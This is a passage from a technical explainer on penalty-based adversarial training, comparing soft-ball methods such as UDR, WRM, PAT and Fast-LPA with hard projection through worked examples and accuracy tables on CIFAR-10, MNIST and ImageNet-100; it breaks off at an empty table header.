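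The published update rule would not leave λ at zero on CIFAR-10 either; λ should have been rising at epoch 200. An image whose largest change is 28/255 has a smoothed cost of about 5, or 160 times ε, which would push λ up sharply. Even the measured mean of 0.034 corresponds to a cost of about 0.2, six times ε. Averaging over images with different distances can only increase this figure, because the smoothed cost gets steeper with distance.

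λ may have reached zero only in the synthetic experiment. It could plausibly settle there if the points in B2 barely move, since the average cost may then stay below ε even without a penalty. On CIFAR-10, λ may have stayed well above zero. The earlier formula for where push and pull cancel, r = τ/λ − η, puts a pixel at 8.7/255 when λ is about 0.37, only slightly below the 0.4 that holds it at 8/255.

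This explains the size of the perturbations but not how tightly they cluster. With a random start and λ = 0.37, roughly a fifth of the steadily pushed pixels would still be between 0.9ε and ε after ten rounds, whereas the measured share in that range is 2.6% of all pixels. The fit is better if the search for these measurements started from the clean image, as it did for the plotted paths.

The direction of the drift would make sense if the code updated λ using the mean change instead of the L∞ distance. The mean change was below ε at the start and end of training, so λ would fall, as Bui and colleagues describe. But as λ fell, the pixels would move further out until the mean change reached ε. By the same formula, λ would then level off at about 0.36, still far from zero.

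A third explanation is a clipping step at about 0.034 that the paper does not mention. This fits the narrow band best, since hard projection also piles pixels up at an edge. But Bui and colleagues state that they apply no explicit projection, and the clipping radius would have had to grow from 0.031 to 0.034 during training.

Running the public code from tuananhbui89 could show which of these explanations is right. The details to check are the starting value of λ, the distance used in its update, and any clipping inside the search loop. Printing λ next to the perturbation sizes would show whether it reaches zero on CIFAR-10. If it does, something other than the published update must be keeping the pixels within 1.1ε. Otherwise, the perturbation sizes are easy to explain, but it is unclear why the paper reports a λ of zero.

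## How do the penalty's parameters change the trained model?

The weight, the temperature, the distance penalized, and the size and number of search steps together determine how far a penalty method moves the training examples. Up to a point, larger movements generally raise robust accuracy and lower natural accuracy.

### The weight in WRM

The effect of the weight γ is easiest to see in WRM, where it stays fixed throughout training. Bui and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each of six values of γ and attacked the trained models with an L∞ radius of 8/255. The last column divides AutoAttack accuracy by natural accuracy, which gives roughly the share of correctly classified images that the model still classifies correctly under attack.

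| 0.5/γ | γ | Natural accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 90.9% | 13.7% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 86.7% | 32.6% | 38% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 83.7% | 39.8% | 48% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 79.4% | 43.6% | 55% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 71.6% | 45.2% | 63% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 65.0% | 43.4% | 67% |

Bui and colleagues, like the WRM code, call the setting in the first column ε, but it is not a radius. An image moves by 0.5/γ times the length of the loss gradient at its altered position, as the earlier balance between gradient and penalty implies. With 0.5/γ = 1, an image moves 0.5 if the gradient's length is 0.5, and 0.1 if it is 0.1.

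The first reductions in the weight raise robust accuracy much more than they lower natural accuracy. Going from 0.1 to 0.5 in the first column adds 18.9 points of AutoAttack accuracy and lowers natural accuracy by 4.2 points. Going from 2 to 5 adds only 1.6 points of AutoAttack accuracy and lowers natural accuracy by 7.8. In the last row, robust accuracy falls even though the surviving share is still rising, because the network misclassifies so many clean images.

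The exact position of the peak is uncertain because Bui and colleagues ran AutoAttack on 1,000 test images, which gives each figure a standard error of about 1.6 points. Their PGD attack, which used all 10,000 test images, also gives a peak at 5, with 47.5% compared to 46.6% at 10.

PGD training in the same study reached 86.4% natural accuracy and 42.5% under AutoAttack. WRM at a similar natural accuracy (86.7%) is about ten points less robust. It is more robust than PGD training only when 0.5/γ is 2 or more, and by then it has lost at least seven points of natural accuracy. Bui and colleagues judged that WRM did not perform reasonably and reported its results only in an appendix. The appendix lists the model with 0.5/γ = 1 as the best for CIFAR-10, which may be a sensible compromise between the two accuracies, though they trained WRM models that were more robust.

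Part of the gap probably comes from the choice of distance. WRM penalizes squared L2 distance, while the test allows every colour value to change by 8/255. Changing every value by that much gives a squared L2 distance of about 3, so at γ = 0.5 the penalty is 1.5 units of loss. The mismatch is worse on MNIST, where the test radius is 0.3. Changing every pixel by 0.3 moves an image an L2 distance of 8.4, almost as much as the average L2 norm of an MNIST image (9.21). Even at γ = 0.05, the best weight that Bui and colleagues found for MNIST, the penalty for this change is 3.5 units of loss, and the model trained with that weight had 4.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. They report that they could roughly reproduce the original MNIST results with the original small network, but that WRM worked much less well with larger networks.

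### The same weight on different models

The strength of an attack at a given penalty weight depends on the model. Sinha and colleagues attacked several trained MNIST models with the same penalty weights and measured the average squared distance that the test images moved. This average differed by orders of magnitude between training methods and was smallest for the WRM model. The distance an image moves is proportional to the loss gradient, so anything that flattens the loss also shortens the perturbations.

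As the model becomes more robust during training, its gradients shrink, and the same penalty weight γ produces milder training examples. A γ that looks right in the first epoch may therefore be too large later. PGD's signed steps don't weaken as gradients shrink.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues show that if the loss never changes by more than K per unit of distance, the best altered example is at most K/(2γ) from the clean one and improves the penalized objective by at most K²/(4γ). Halving the penalty weight γ doubles both limits.

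These formulas help little in choosing γ because K is hard to compute for a deep network. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues cite upper bounds of around a million for AlexNet, an early image classifier. Two CIFAR-10 images can be at most about 55 apart, so a bound that large doesn't rule out any possible distance. In practice, people have to choose γ by trial and error, or measure the distances during training and adjust γ accordingly.

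The weight also affects how far the altered training examples can shift from one model update to the next. When the search has a single peak, Sinha and colleagues bound how far that peak can move when the model's parameters change. For squared L2 distance, the bound is proportional to 1/(2γ − L), where L is the smoothness constant of the loss. If 2γ exceeds L by 1 instead of 10, the bound is ten times as large for the same update. When 2γ is below L, the bound no longer applies, and a small update may make a different peak the highest.

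### Temperature

In UDR, the penalty's slope outside the ball is λ/τ, where τ is the temperature. Bui and colleagues varied τ on CIFAR-10. Very small values hardly improved robustness, while τ = 1.0 reduced natural accuracy to 68.7%. They chose τ = 2η, twice the step size, which gave UDR-PGD a natural accuracy of 86.4%.

The earlier single-pixel example helps explain both extremes. The loss always rises with the pixel's value, the search takes ten steps of 2/255, the radius is 8/255, and λ is 0.4. As before, the pull gets stronger once the pixel is outside the ball. Offsets are in units of 1/255.

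| τ | Share removed by each pull outside the ball | Offset after ten rounds | Longer-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| η/4 | 160% | 4.0 | cycles between about −6 and 8 |
| η/2 | 80% | 4.0 | cycles between 2 and 8 |
| η | 40% | 7.9 | cycles between 6 and 8 |
| 2η | 20% | 8.0 | stays at 8 |
| 4η | 10% | 12.7 | approaches 18 |
| 1.0 | 0.3% | 19.7 | grows until the pixel range stops it |

At τ = 1.0, the penalty has the same slope inside and outside the ball. The pixel moves almost as far as ten unrestrained steps can take it, nearly 2.5 times the intended radius. Perturbations this large could account for most of the lost natural accuracy. In the PGD runs by Liu and colleagues, natural accuracy fell by about 1.3 points for each extra 1/255 of training radius between 6/255 and 12/255. Extending that line to 19.7/255 gives about 69%, close to the observed 68.7%. The match is partly luck, because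 19.7/255 is well outside the range of the data and the two studies trained their networks differently.

At the other extreme, theory predicts that a very small τ turns the soft ball into a hard one. UDR would then be no more robust than PGD training, which fits what Bui and colleagues found. But with a finite step size, a small τ can make the examples weaker than PGD's. When τ is η/2, the pull moves the pixel most of the way back to its clean value every fourth round. When τ is η/4, it moves the pixel past the clean value to the other side. If τ is below λη/2, each pull on a pixel outside the ball leaves it further from its clean value than before, and the search diverges until the final clipping.

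In principle, λ could compensate for a poor τ, since only their ratio matters outside the ball. At τ = 1.0, holding the pixel at 8/255 would take a λ of 25.5. The update would raise λ because the average distance is too large, but Bui and colleagues describe its learning rate as very small. λ therefore probably never got close to 25, and the initial choice of τ largely decided how strong the pull was.

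### Balancing the push and the pull

UDR applies the push and the pull as separate steps because the cost gradient on MNIST was about 600 times the loss gradient. The cost is half the squared distance, so its gradient is the perturbation itself, which ranges from −0.3 to 0.3 because the radius is 0.3. Bui and colleagues note that the gradient's values are most often near ±0.01, which is the step size. The loss gradient is a different quantity, with a range of ±0.0005.

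A single combined step could still work with a suitable weight. With λ = 1/600, for example, a pixel with a constant loss gradient of 0.0005 would stop at an offset of 0.3. But the right weight depends on the loss gradient, which varies between pixels and images and changes as the model trains.

The effect of a given penalty weight can even depend on how the code computes the loss. If a program averages the loss over a batch of 128 images before taking the gradient, each image's gradient is 128 times smaller. Unless the program also averages the distance penalty, the effect is the same as multiplying the penalty weight by 128. Such averaging might explain part of the 600-fold gap, which would otherwise be about 5-fold.

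Taking the sign of the loss gradient removes these dependencies because every push has size η, so the balance depends only on λ, τ, the step size and the pixel's offset. This makes λ easier to transfer between models, although the examples no longer move further where the loss is steeper.

### The choice of distance

An L∞ penalty pulls only the most-changed pixel back toward its original value, because a slight change to any other pixel doesn't affect the largest change. Half the squared L2 distance pulls back every altered pixel in proportion to its change. Bui and colleagues also list the L1 distance, which pulls back every altered pixel by the same amount.

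This example compares them on three pixels with changes of 0.31, 0.25 and 0.05. It uses the MNIST settings (a step size of 0.01, τ = 0.02 and a radius of 0.3), sets λ to 0.4 and applies the steeper slope to the whole image. One pull gives the following results.

| Cost | First pixel | Second pixel | Third pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pull | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| L∞ | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
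| Half squared L2 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| L1 | 0.11 | 0.05 | −0.15 |

If the search starts from the clean image instead of a random point, many pixels tie for the largest change, so the L∞ penalty's pull depends on how the software breaks ties.

The temperature also has a different effect under each cost. With τ = 2η, the L2 pull removes a share λ/2 of each offset outside the ball. The L∞ and L1 pulls subtract a fixed λ/2, on a scale where 1 is the full range from black to white. At λ = 0.4 this is 0.2, more than six times the CIFAR-10 radius. The rule τ = 2η therefore suits the squared L2 cost but could make the pull far too strong for the others.

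### The size and number of steps

The penalty matters only if the search can move far enough for the penalty to restrain it. The table shows the step size multiplied by the number of steps for each dataset in the main experiments by Bui and colleagues.

| Dataset | Radius | Step size | Steps | Total reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.01 | 40 | 1.33 × radius |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 2/255 | 10 | 2.5 × radius |
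| CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 10 | 1 × radius |

On CIFAR-100, a search from the clean image could reach the edge of the ball but not cross it, even with no penalty. Pixels can leave the ball only because the search starts at a random point, which lets them move up to twice the radius from the clean image. The choice between a soft ball and hard projection can therefore make less difference than on CIFAR-10, where every pixel pushed steadily in one direction would leave the ball.

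If the weight is too small, the offset depends on the number of steps. In the CIFAR-10 pixel example with τ = 4/255, λ = 0.1 gives an offset of 16/255 after ten steps, 25/255 after twenty and 33/255 after forty. With λ = 0.4, the offset is about 8/255 in all three cases. Anyone who tunes a small weight with ten steps and then trains with twenty is therefore using a considerably stronger attack. Some attacks start with a small weight and raise it during the search, which allows early exploration but still pulls the final example back toward the original input.

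Changing the step size η has a less obvious effect because the rule τ = 2η changes τ as well. If the steps shrink from 2/255 to 1/255 and their number doubles, while τ stays at 4/255 and λ at 0.4, the pixel settles near 9/255 instead of 8/255. If τ shrinks with the step size, the pull outside the ball becomes too strong for the smaller push, and the pixel cycles between about 6.4/255 and 8/255. Keeping τ fixed seems the better default for smaller steps, though the difference is small here.

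WRM's unsigned steps have a similar problem. For a constant loss gradient of length 1, the penalized objective peaks at a distance of 0.1 for γ = 5, 1 for γ = 0.5 and 10 for γ = 0.05. Fifteen steps with a step size of 0.1 reach distances of 0.1, 0.79 and 1.40. Cutting γ from 0.5 to 0.05 less than doubles the distance reached, because the search ends long before the peak.

Larger steps help only up to a point. The convergence guarantee for the search by Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues requires a step size below 2/(L + 2γ). With L = 10, this limit is 0.1 at γ = 5 and about 0.2 at γ = 0.05, so making the penalty 100 times lighter only about doubles the allowed step size.

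Multiplying the whole objective by 0.5/γ evens out the progress. The peak doesn't move, but the penalty now shrinks the perturbation by the same fraction at each step, whatever the penalty weight. With a step size of 0.1 and a linear loss, fifteen steps then cover 79% of the distance to the peak for all three weights. On a real network, a small penalty weight would still need care, because the rescaling also magnifies the curvature of the loss.

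### The radius in a soft-ball method

The radius ε still matters without projection. Liu and colleagues tested their PGD and UDR networks with AutoAttack at a radius of 8/255, whatever radius they used in training.

| Training radius | PGD natural | PGD AutoAttack | UDR natural | UDR AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 84.80% | 41.62% | 83.87% | 42.81% |
| 10/255 | 82.32% | 43.17% | 81.49% | 43.85% |
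| 12/255 | 79.55% | 44.48% | 78.67% | 45.47% |

Raising the radius from 8/255 to 12/255 lowers UDR's natural accuracy by 5.2 points and raises its robust accuracy by 2.7 points. For PGD training, the corresponding changes are 5.3 and 2.9 points. Changing the nominal radius therefore has almost the same effect with the soft ball as with the hard ball, which is consistent with the small overshoot that Bui and colleagues measured.

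Liu and colleagues' own method also has a parameter called γ, but it limits how unevenly training can weight the altered images and does not directly affect their distance from the clean ones. Raising it from 0 to 0.2 reduced natural accuracy from 84.8% to 80.4%, so lower natural accuracy does not always mean larger perturbations.

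## What if the distance has no simple projection, or there is no fixed radius?

A penalty is especially useful when the distance has no simple projection formula, as with distances meant to match human perception. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) uses a penalty for this reason. Its method, Perceptual Adversarial Training (PAT), aims to protect a classifier against many kinds of small change at once, including slight shifts in position or colour that can be large in L2 or L∞ distance.

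### A distance based on a network's activations

PAT measures distance with LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which compares how a neural network responds to two images. The calculation has four steps:

1. Run each image through a convolutional network and record the activations of several layers. Each position in a layer has a list of activations, one per channel.
2. Scale every list to length 1.
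3. Divide each layer's activations by the square root of its number of positions, so that large layers do not dominate.
4. Join all the numbers into one long vector, φ(x).

The LPIPS distance is the L2 distance between the two vectors:

$$d(x_1,x_2)=\lVert\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\rVert_2$$

Suppose a network has one position with two channels. Scaling the activations (3, 4) and (4, 3) to unit length gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which are about 0.28 apart. The distance between (3, 4) and (6, 8) is zero, because they differ only in length, which the scaling removes.

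To check the distance against human perception, Laidlaw and colleagues showed people an original image and an altered one for one second each and asked whether they were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. LPIPS distances from AlexNet had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of people who noticed a difference. The correlation is between averages for each attack and radius, so it is weaker evidence about single images.

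### Projecting onto an LPIPS ball

An LPIPS ball looks like an L2 ball if we consider only the activations, but shrinking the difference between φ(x′) and φ(x), as L2 projection does, almost never produces the activations of an image. Every list of activations must have length 1, and a point between two different lists of length 1 is always shorter. For example, the point halfway between (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) is (0.7, 0.7), which has length 0.99. The projection therefore has to search among images, and the permitted images do not form a convex set.

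Perceptual PGD, the first of two attacks that Laidlaw and colleagues propose, approximates both parts of PGD. For the step that increases the loss, it treats φ as linear near the current image. If J is the matrix of φ's derivatives and g is the gradient of the loss, the best small step is proportional to (JᵀJ)⁻¹g. Inverting JᵀJ would take too much computation, so the attack approximates the step with five rounds of the conjugate gradient method.

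For the projection, it repeats a Newton step until the image is inside the ball:

$$x'\leftarrow x'-\frac{d(x',x)-\varepsilon+s}{\lVert\nabla d\rVert_2^2}\,\nabla d$$

Here ∇d is the gradient of the distance with respect to x′, and s = 0.01 is a small margin. With L2 distance, one step would land just inside the ball, on the line to the clean image, but with LPIPS it usually takes two or three steps. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried bisection, which looks for a point at distance ε on the straight line between the clean and altered images. Bisection would find the nearest point in an L2 ball, but neither method is guaranteed to do so in an LPIPS ball.

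The choice between bisection and Newton's method can change the measured robustness considerably. When the distance was measured with AlexNet, one PAT-trained classifier had 45.2% accuracy under Perceptual PGD with bisection and 28.7% with Newton's method. When the classifier's own activations defined the distance, bisection gave the stronger attack, with 43.3% accuracy compared with 49.7% for Newton's method.

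### The hinge penalty in the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack

The second attack, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA), uses a hinge penalty:

$$\max_{x'}\;L(x')-\lambda\max\big(0,\;d(x',x)-\varepsilon\big)$$

As with the earlier hinge, a large enough weight makes the best point the same as under a hard limit.

LPA starts with λ = 0.01 and runs a series of gradient steps. If the image ends outside the ball, LPA multiplies λ by 10 and continues. λ can reach 100 by the fifth round. If the image is still outside after that round, LPA projects it once, at the end.

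LPA also controls the size of each step in LPIPS distance. It scales the gradient to length 1, makes a small trial move in that direction to measure how fast the LPIPS distance changes, and uses that rate to set the step. The step size shrinks from about ε to ε/10 over each round.

On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of the ImageNet photographs, a PAT-trained classifier had 29.2% accuracy under Perceptual PGD and 2.4% under LPA, both with an AlexNet radius of 0.5. Some of this gap is probably because LPA's changes were more visible, since people noticed 27% of them but only 9% of Perceptual PGD's. When Perceptual PGD's radius was doubled to 1, people noticed a similar share of its changes (25%), and it succeeded on 91.8% of images, compared with 98.4% for LPA at 0.5.

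LPIPS is also vulnerable to adversarial attacks, because it uses a neural network. A search for high loss at a low LPIPS distance may therefore exploit errors in the distance as well as in the classifier. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) describes several attempts to build perceptual distances that resist these attacks, including an adversarially trained version of LPIPS.

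### Fast-LPA

LPA is too slow for training, so PAT uses a shorter version called Fast-LPA. It has a single round of T steps, does not search for a suitable λ, and skips the final projection. At step t, the weight and step size are

$$\lambda_t=10^{t/T},\qquad \eta_t=\varepsilon\cdot 0.1^{t/T}$$

The weight therefore rises from about 1 to 10 while the step size falls to ε/10. Early in the search, the image can leave the ball if the loss is steep enough, but the stronger penalty later pulls it back.

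A one-dimensional example shows how far the image might end up. Suppose T = 10, the search starts at the clean image, and the loss rises at a constant rate with LPIPS distance. Every step has a fixed length, so once the image is outside the ball, λ determines only whether it moves outward or inward.

| Rise in loss per unit of distance | Largest distance during the search | Final distance |
|---|---|---|
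| 1 | 1.4ε | 1.1ε |
| 3 | 2.3ε | 1.2ε |
| 12 | 3.5ε | 3.5ε |

In the second row, the image keeps moving outward until λ exceeds 3 at the fifth step, and the remaining steps are too short to bring it all the way back. In the last row, λ never exceeds the slope, so the image never turns around.

Such overshoot is acceptable in training because an image slightly outside the ball usually still fits its label, so the model trains on a harder example. Training can still suffer if the overshoot is large enough to make the label doubtful. In evaluation, an image outside the ball would count as a failure at radius ε even though the attacker had exceeded ε, and the reported robust accuracy would be too low, so LPA keeps its final projection.

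The evidence for the exact schedule is mixed. On CIFAR-10, Laidlaw and colleagues measured the share of images that a model classified correctly under all of several attacks. The share was 21.9% with both schedules, 17.2% with only the step size held constant and 8.1% with only λ held constant. But it was 19.6% with both held constant, and that model had the highest average accuracy over the individual attacks.

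### The cost of training

When the classifier is also used to compute the distance, Fast-LPA with T steps needs 2T + 1 forward passes through the network and T + 1 backward passes. Each step uses one forward pass to compute both the loss and the distance, and another to set the step size. The clean image needs one more forward pass. PGD with T steps needs T forward passes and T backward passes.

With ten steps, Fast-LPA takes 21 forward and 11 backward passes, while PGD takes 10 of each. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, Fast-LPA's search takes about 40% longer than PGD's. Perceptual PGD would need roughly 120 forward and 110 backward passes, assuming three Newton steps per projection. So the penalty makes this kind of training practical.

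Using a separate network for the distance raises Fast-LPA's count to 3T + 1 forward and 2T + 1 backward passes, although some of these go through the smaller AlexNet. PAT also saves time by attacking only the images that the classifier already gets right, which raises natural accuracy but lowers robustness. On CIFAR-10, attacking every image instead lowered natural accuracy from 82.4% to 74.5% and raised the share of images classified correctly under every attack from 21.9% to 26.8%.

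### Robustness to unfamiliar attacks

Laidlaw and colleagues tested PAT on ImageNet-100 with five attacks not used in training. These were an L∞ attack, an L2 attack, a JPEG attack that alters an image's frequencies, a spatial attack that shifts pixels slightly, and a recolouring attack. The last column gives the share of images that the classifier got right under all five.

| Training | Natural | L∞ | L2 | JPEG | Spatial | Recolouring | All five |
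|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% |
| PGD, L2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% |
| PAT, own distance | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% |
| PAT, AlexNet distance | 75.7% | 46.8% | 41.0% | 55.9% | 39.0% | 40.8% | 25.5% |

PAT does better than L2 training against the spatial and recolouring attacks, but not against the L∞, L2 and JPEG attacks. The AlexNet version has twice the combined score of L2 training at about the same natural accuracy, so PAT did not simply trade natural accuracy for robustness.

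The choice of distance probably explains much of this. Laidlaw and colleagues found that different attacks of similar visibility had similar LPIPS distances but very different L2 and L∞ distances. A single LPIPS radius can therefore cover all of them, while an L2 ball would have to be very large to do so.

The CIFAR-10 tests omitted the JPEG attack. Against the other four attacks combined, PAT had 21.9% accuracy with its own distance and 27.8% with AlexNet's, compared with 1.0% for L∞ PGD training and 4.0% for L2. But PAT's natural accuracy was lower, at 82.4% with its own distance and 71.6% with AlexNet's, compared with 86.8% for L∞ PGD training and 85.0% for L2. PAT was also clearly worse than PGD training against the attacks used in that training. Under L∞ attacks, for example, PAT with its own distance had 30.2% accuracy and L∞ PGD training had 49.0%.

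Training on the worst of all four attacks gave a combined score of 21.4% and 84.0% natural accuracy, almost the same as PAT with its own distance. But it took four times as long and requires knowing the attacks in advance. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) accordingly groups LPIPS-based training with defences against attacks the defender does not know.

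Neither version of PAT is very robust to LPA, the full version of the attack used in its training. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under LPA was 2.1% for the version that uses the model's own distance and 9.8% for the version that uses AlexNet's.

### Adding projection to PAT

Laidlaw and colleagues also trained a CIFAR-10 model with a projection at the end of Fast-LPA. The table compares it with two models trained without projection. In all three cases, the model being trained was also used to compute the distance.

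| Training search | Natural | L∞ | L2 | Spatial | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.5, no projection | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 21.9% |
| ε = 0.5, projection | 83.9% | 35.7% | 38.5% | 17.9% | 5.8% |
| ε = 0.4, no projection | 84.1% | 31.1% | 36.3% | 10.3% | 4.9% |

Projection improved accuracy against L∞ and L2 attacks but reduced the combined score by almost three quarters, mainly because of the spatial attack.

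Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that leaving out the projection increases the effective training radius. The last row supports this, because an unprojected search with a smaller radius gives a combined score similar to that of the projected search, although their spatial accuracies differ (10.3% versus 17.9%). Training with projection at a radius above 0.5 would test this more directly. If it recovered the 21.9%, the benefit of dropping the projection would be speed rather than better training examples.

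Another experiment also suggests that the size of the perturbations matters. Ordinary adversarial training against the spatial attack gave 53.9% accuracy under that attack, compared with 64.5% for PAT with AlexNet's distance. Doubling the radius in ordinary adversarial training raised its accuracy to 76.1%.

### When approximate projection weakens the attack

Fast-LPA's errors leave images too far out. An approximate projection can have the opposite fault, as happened with the Wasserstein distance between images, which depends on how far brightness has to move. Moving 10% of an image's brightness by one pixel gives a distance of 0.1. (WRM uses a Wasserstein distance between datasets instead.)

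Projecting onto a Wasserstein ball requires a transport plan, which lists how much brightness moves from each pixel to every other. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the plan has about 23 billion entries. Allowing brightness to move only within a 5-by-5 neighbourhood reduces this to 3.8 million, but each PGD step still requires solving a large optimization problem.

*Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* makes the projection easier by adding an entropy term, which favours plans that spread brightness over many small moves. The result always lies in the ball, but it may not be the nearest point.

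In *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, Wu, Wang and Yu (2020) tested this approximation on two random vectors at a Wasserstein distance of 0.797. Projecting one vector onto a ball of radius 0.5 around the other should give a distance of 0.5. The approximation gave between 0.267 and 0.437, depending on the strength of the entropy term. With a radius of 1, the vector was already inside the ball and should not have moved, but its distance fell to between 0.356 and 0.555.

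The approximate projection therefore acts like a constant pull toward the clean image. If the steps that increase the loss are small, the pull cancels them and the attack stays near the centre of the ball. A weaker entropy term reduces the error, but it slows the method and eventually causes numerical failures.

This made ordinary classifiers look robust. At a radius of 0.005, a CIFAR-10 network had 65.6% accuracy under the approximate attack, even after Wu and colleagues tuned the entropy term. With exact projection, its accuracy was 3.4%. The original paper had also reported about 3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but at a radius of 0.1, twenty times as large.

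Even the exact projection uses a penalty. Wu and colleagues add λ times the cost of the transport plan to the squared distance that the projection minimizes. For any fixed λ, they can then solve for each pixel's outgoing brightness separately. They use bisection to find the λ that brings the cost to the limit, usually in 15 rounds. This works because the projection problem is convex, unlike the search for the highest loss.

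They also tried the Frank-Wolfe method, which needs no projection onto the ball. At each step, it finds the permitted plan that would most increase a linear approximation of the loss, then moves part of the way toward it. The permitted plans form a convex set, so each step stays within it. This guarantee would not hold for an LPIPS ball, which is not convex. The Frank-Wolfe attack reduced accuracy to 3.7%.

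The weak projection also harmed training. On CIFAR-10, a model trained with the Frank-Wolfe attack had 56.8% accuracy against all three attacks at a radius of 0.005, compared with 41.2% for one trained with the approximate projection. On MNIST, at a radius of 0.5, the figures were 59.7% and 0.6%. A search that stops well inside the ball can do more harm than Fast-LPA's modest overshoot.

### Randomly smoothed classifiers

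Randomized smoothing, the defence that takes the most common prediction over noisy copies of an input, has no single target radius. It certifies a different radius for each image. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the model gives the correct class on a share p of the noisy copies, the certified L2 radius is

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 1, a share of 84% gives a radius of about 1, and 99% gives 2.3. If p is 50% or less, the formula certifies nothing. A common measure of success is the average certified radius over all test images, with misclassified images counted as zero.

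Wang and colleagues tested their learned penalty weight on MNIST by adding it to SmoothAdv, which trains smoothed classifiers with PGD. With noise of σ = 1, the average certified radius rose from 1.776 to 1.788, an increase of less than 1%. Certified accuracy at a radius of 2.75 rose from 12.0% to 13.8%, while accuracy without an attack fell from 95.7% to 95.6%. The gains were smaller with less noise. A slightly larger training radius might produce the same pattern, so the results do not show that the soft limit itself helps.

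Higher starting values of λ noticeably improved accuracy without an attack and reduced certified accuracy at large radii. The starting value should have mattered little if the update reliably brought the average distance to its target, so the learned weight may have behaved much like a fixed one.

*Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers* (Yang, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) combines smoothing with the fixed weight γ of WRM. It maximizes the loss minus γ times the squared distance, both averaged over the noise. The published update has no projection, although the paper calls the search PGD. At the step size used, 0.5/γ, the distance penalty cancels the whole previous perturbation, so apart from the effect of the noise, each step builds a new perturbation from the latest gradient.

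WRM needs smooth activations, but averaging over Gaussian noise makes the loss smooth even for a ReLU network. Yang and colleagues prove that if the loss lies between 0 and M, the smoothness constant of the averaged loss is at most 2M/σ². The penalized problem then has a single peak if the penalty weight γ exceeds M/σ². With M = 1 and their usual σ of 0.1, this condition is γ > 100. They used weights between 0.25 and 5, so the bound does not guarantee a single peak in their experiments.

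Their method reached 66.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L2 radius of 0.92, compared with 48.7% for SmoothAdv and 50.4% for TRADES. It also had the highest natural accuracy of the three (85.4%). These are large gains, but the PGD baseline in the comparison was probably faulty or trained with unsuitable settings. Its robust accuracy was only 0.88%, whereas the L2-trained model of Laidlaw and colleagues had 47.8% accuracy under AutoAttack at a slightly larger radius of 1.

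The main test also used only a 20-step PGD attack, and random noise can make gradient attacks less effective. Yang and colleagues compared certified accuracy on MNIST, where their method came close to SmoothAdv.

### Perturbations inside language models

Latent adversarial training perturbs a language model's internal activations instead of its input, and usually keeps the perturbation in an L2 ball by projection. *Same Question, Different Words* (Fu and Barez, 2025) drops the projection in a method meant to make models less sensitive to rewording.

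Their search reverses the usual roles of loss and distance. It looks for the largest perturbation δ that changes the loss by no more than ε:

$$\max_\delta\;\lVert\delta\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad |J_\delta-J_0|\le\varepsilon$$

Fu and Barez limit how much a perturbation can change the language model's loss, as a proxy for requiring that a paraphrase keep its meaning. Projection is impractical because the set of permitted perturbations depends on the whole network. They instead subtract a penalty of λ(|J_δ − J₀| − ε) from the size of the perturbation, where J₀ is the loss without the perturbation, J_δ is the loss with it, and ε is the limit. Each input has its own λ, which rises when the loss increases by more than ε and falls otherwise. They update the logarithm of λ, so λ can never become negative, whereas the weight in the published UDR update can.

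The idea comes from a test with 100 queries and ten paraphrases of each. For each query, the test measured the distance between the model's activations for the original and for its worst paraphrase. Larger distances tended to go with larger drops in answer quality, but the correlation was only 0.36. The constraint also limits what the model can learn from these perturbations, since each one is supposed to raise the loss by at most ε.

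The results are modest. Fu and Barez measured how often a judge model preferred the trained model's answers to GPT-4's. For Llama-3-8b, their method's average win rate over paraphrases was 15.48%, compared with 15.39% for ordinary fine-tuning and 14.98% for latent adversarial training. On the worst paraphrase of each query, the rates were 1.99%, 1.44% and 2.04%, respectively. For Mistral-7b, their method improved the average more clearly, from 12.62% with ordinary fine-tuning to 14.05%.

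In a separate set of runs with Llama-3-8b, setting λ to zero lowered the worst-case rate from 4.98% to 1.56%, which suggests that the penalty helps. But the full method's rate in the main Llama-3-8b comparison was 1.99%, about three points lower than in these runs. That difference is larger than any gap in worst-case rate between the full method and the other training methods in the main comparison, so the evidence for an advantage over projection is weak.

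## Do models trained with penalties resist attacks better?

UDR provides the most direct evidence because each soft-ball model has a hard-ball counterpart with the same architecture, nominal radius, step size and number of steps. Bui and colleagues trained these pairs with the losses of PGD training, TRADES and MART. The soft-ball model was more robust in every pair, but most of the gains were small, and a later study reproduced only some of them.

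### Matched comparisons on three datasets

The networks were a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a small convolutional network for MNIST. The radius in both training and testing was 8/255 for CIFAR-10, 0.01 for CIFAR-100 and 0.3 for MNIST. The PGD attack took 200 steps and covered all 10,000 test images, while AutoAttack covered only 1,000. Each cell of the table lists the figure for hard projection first, then the one for the soft ball.

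| Dataset | Loss | Natural accuracy | Under PGD | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
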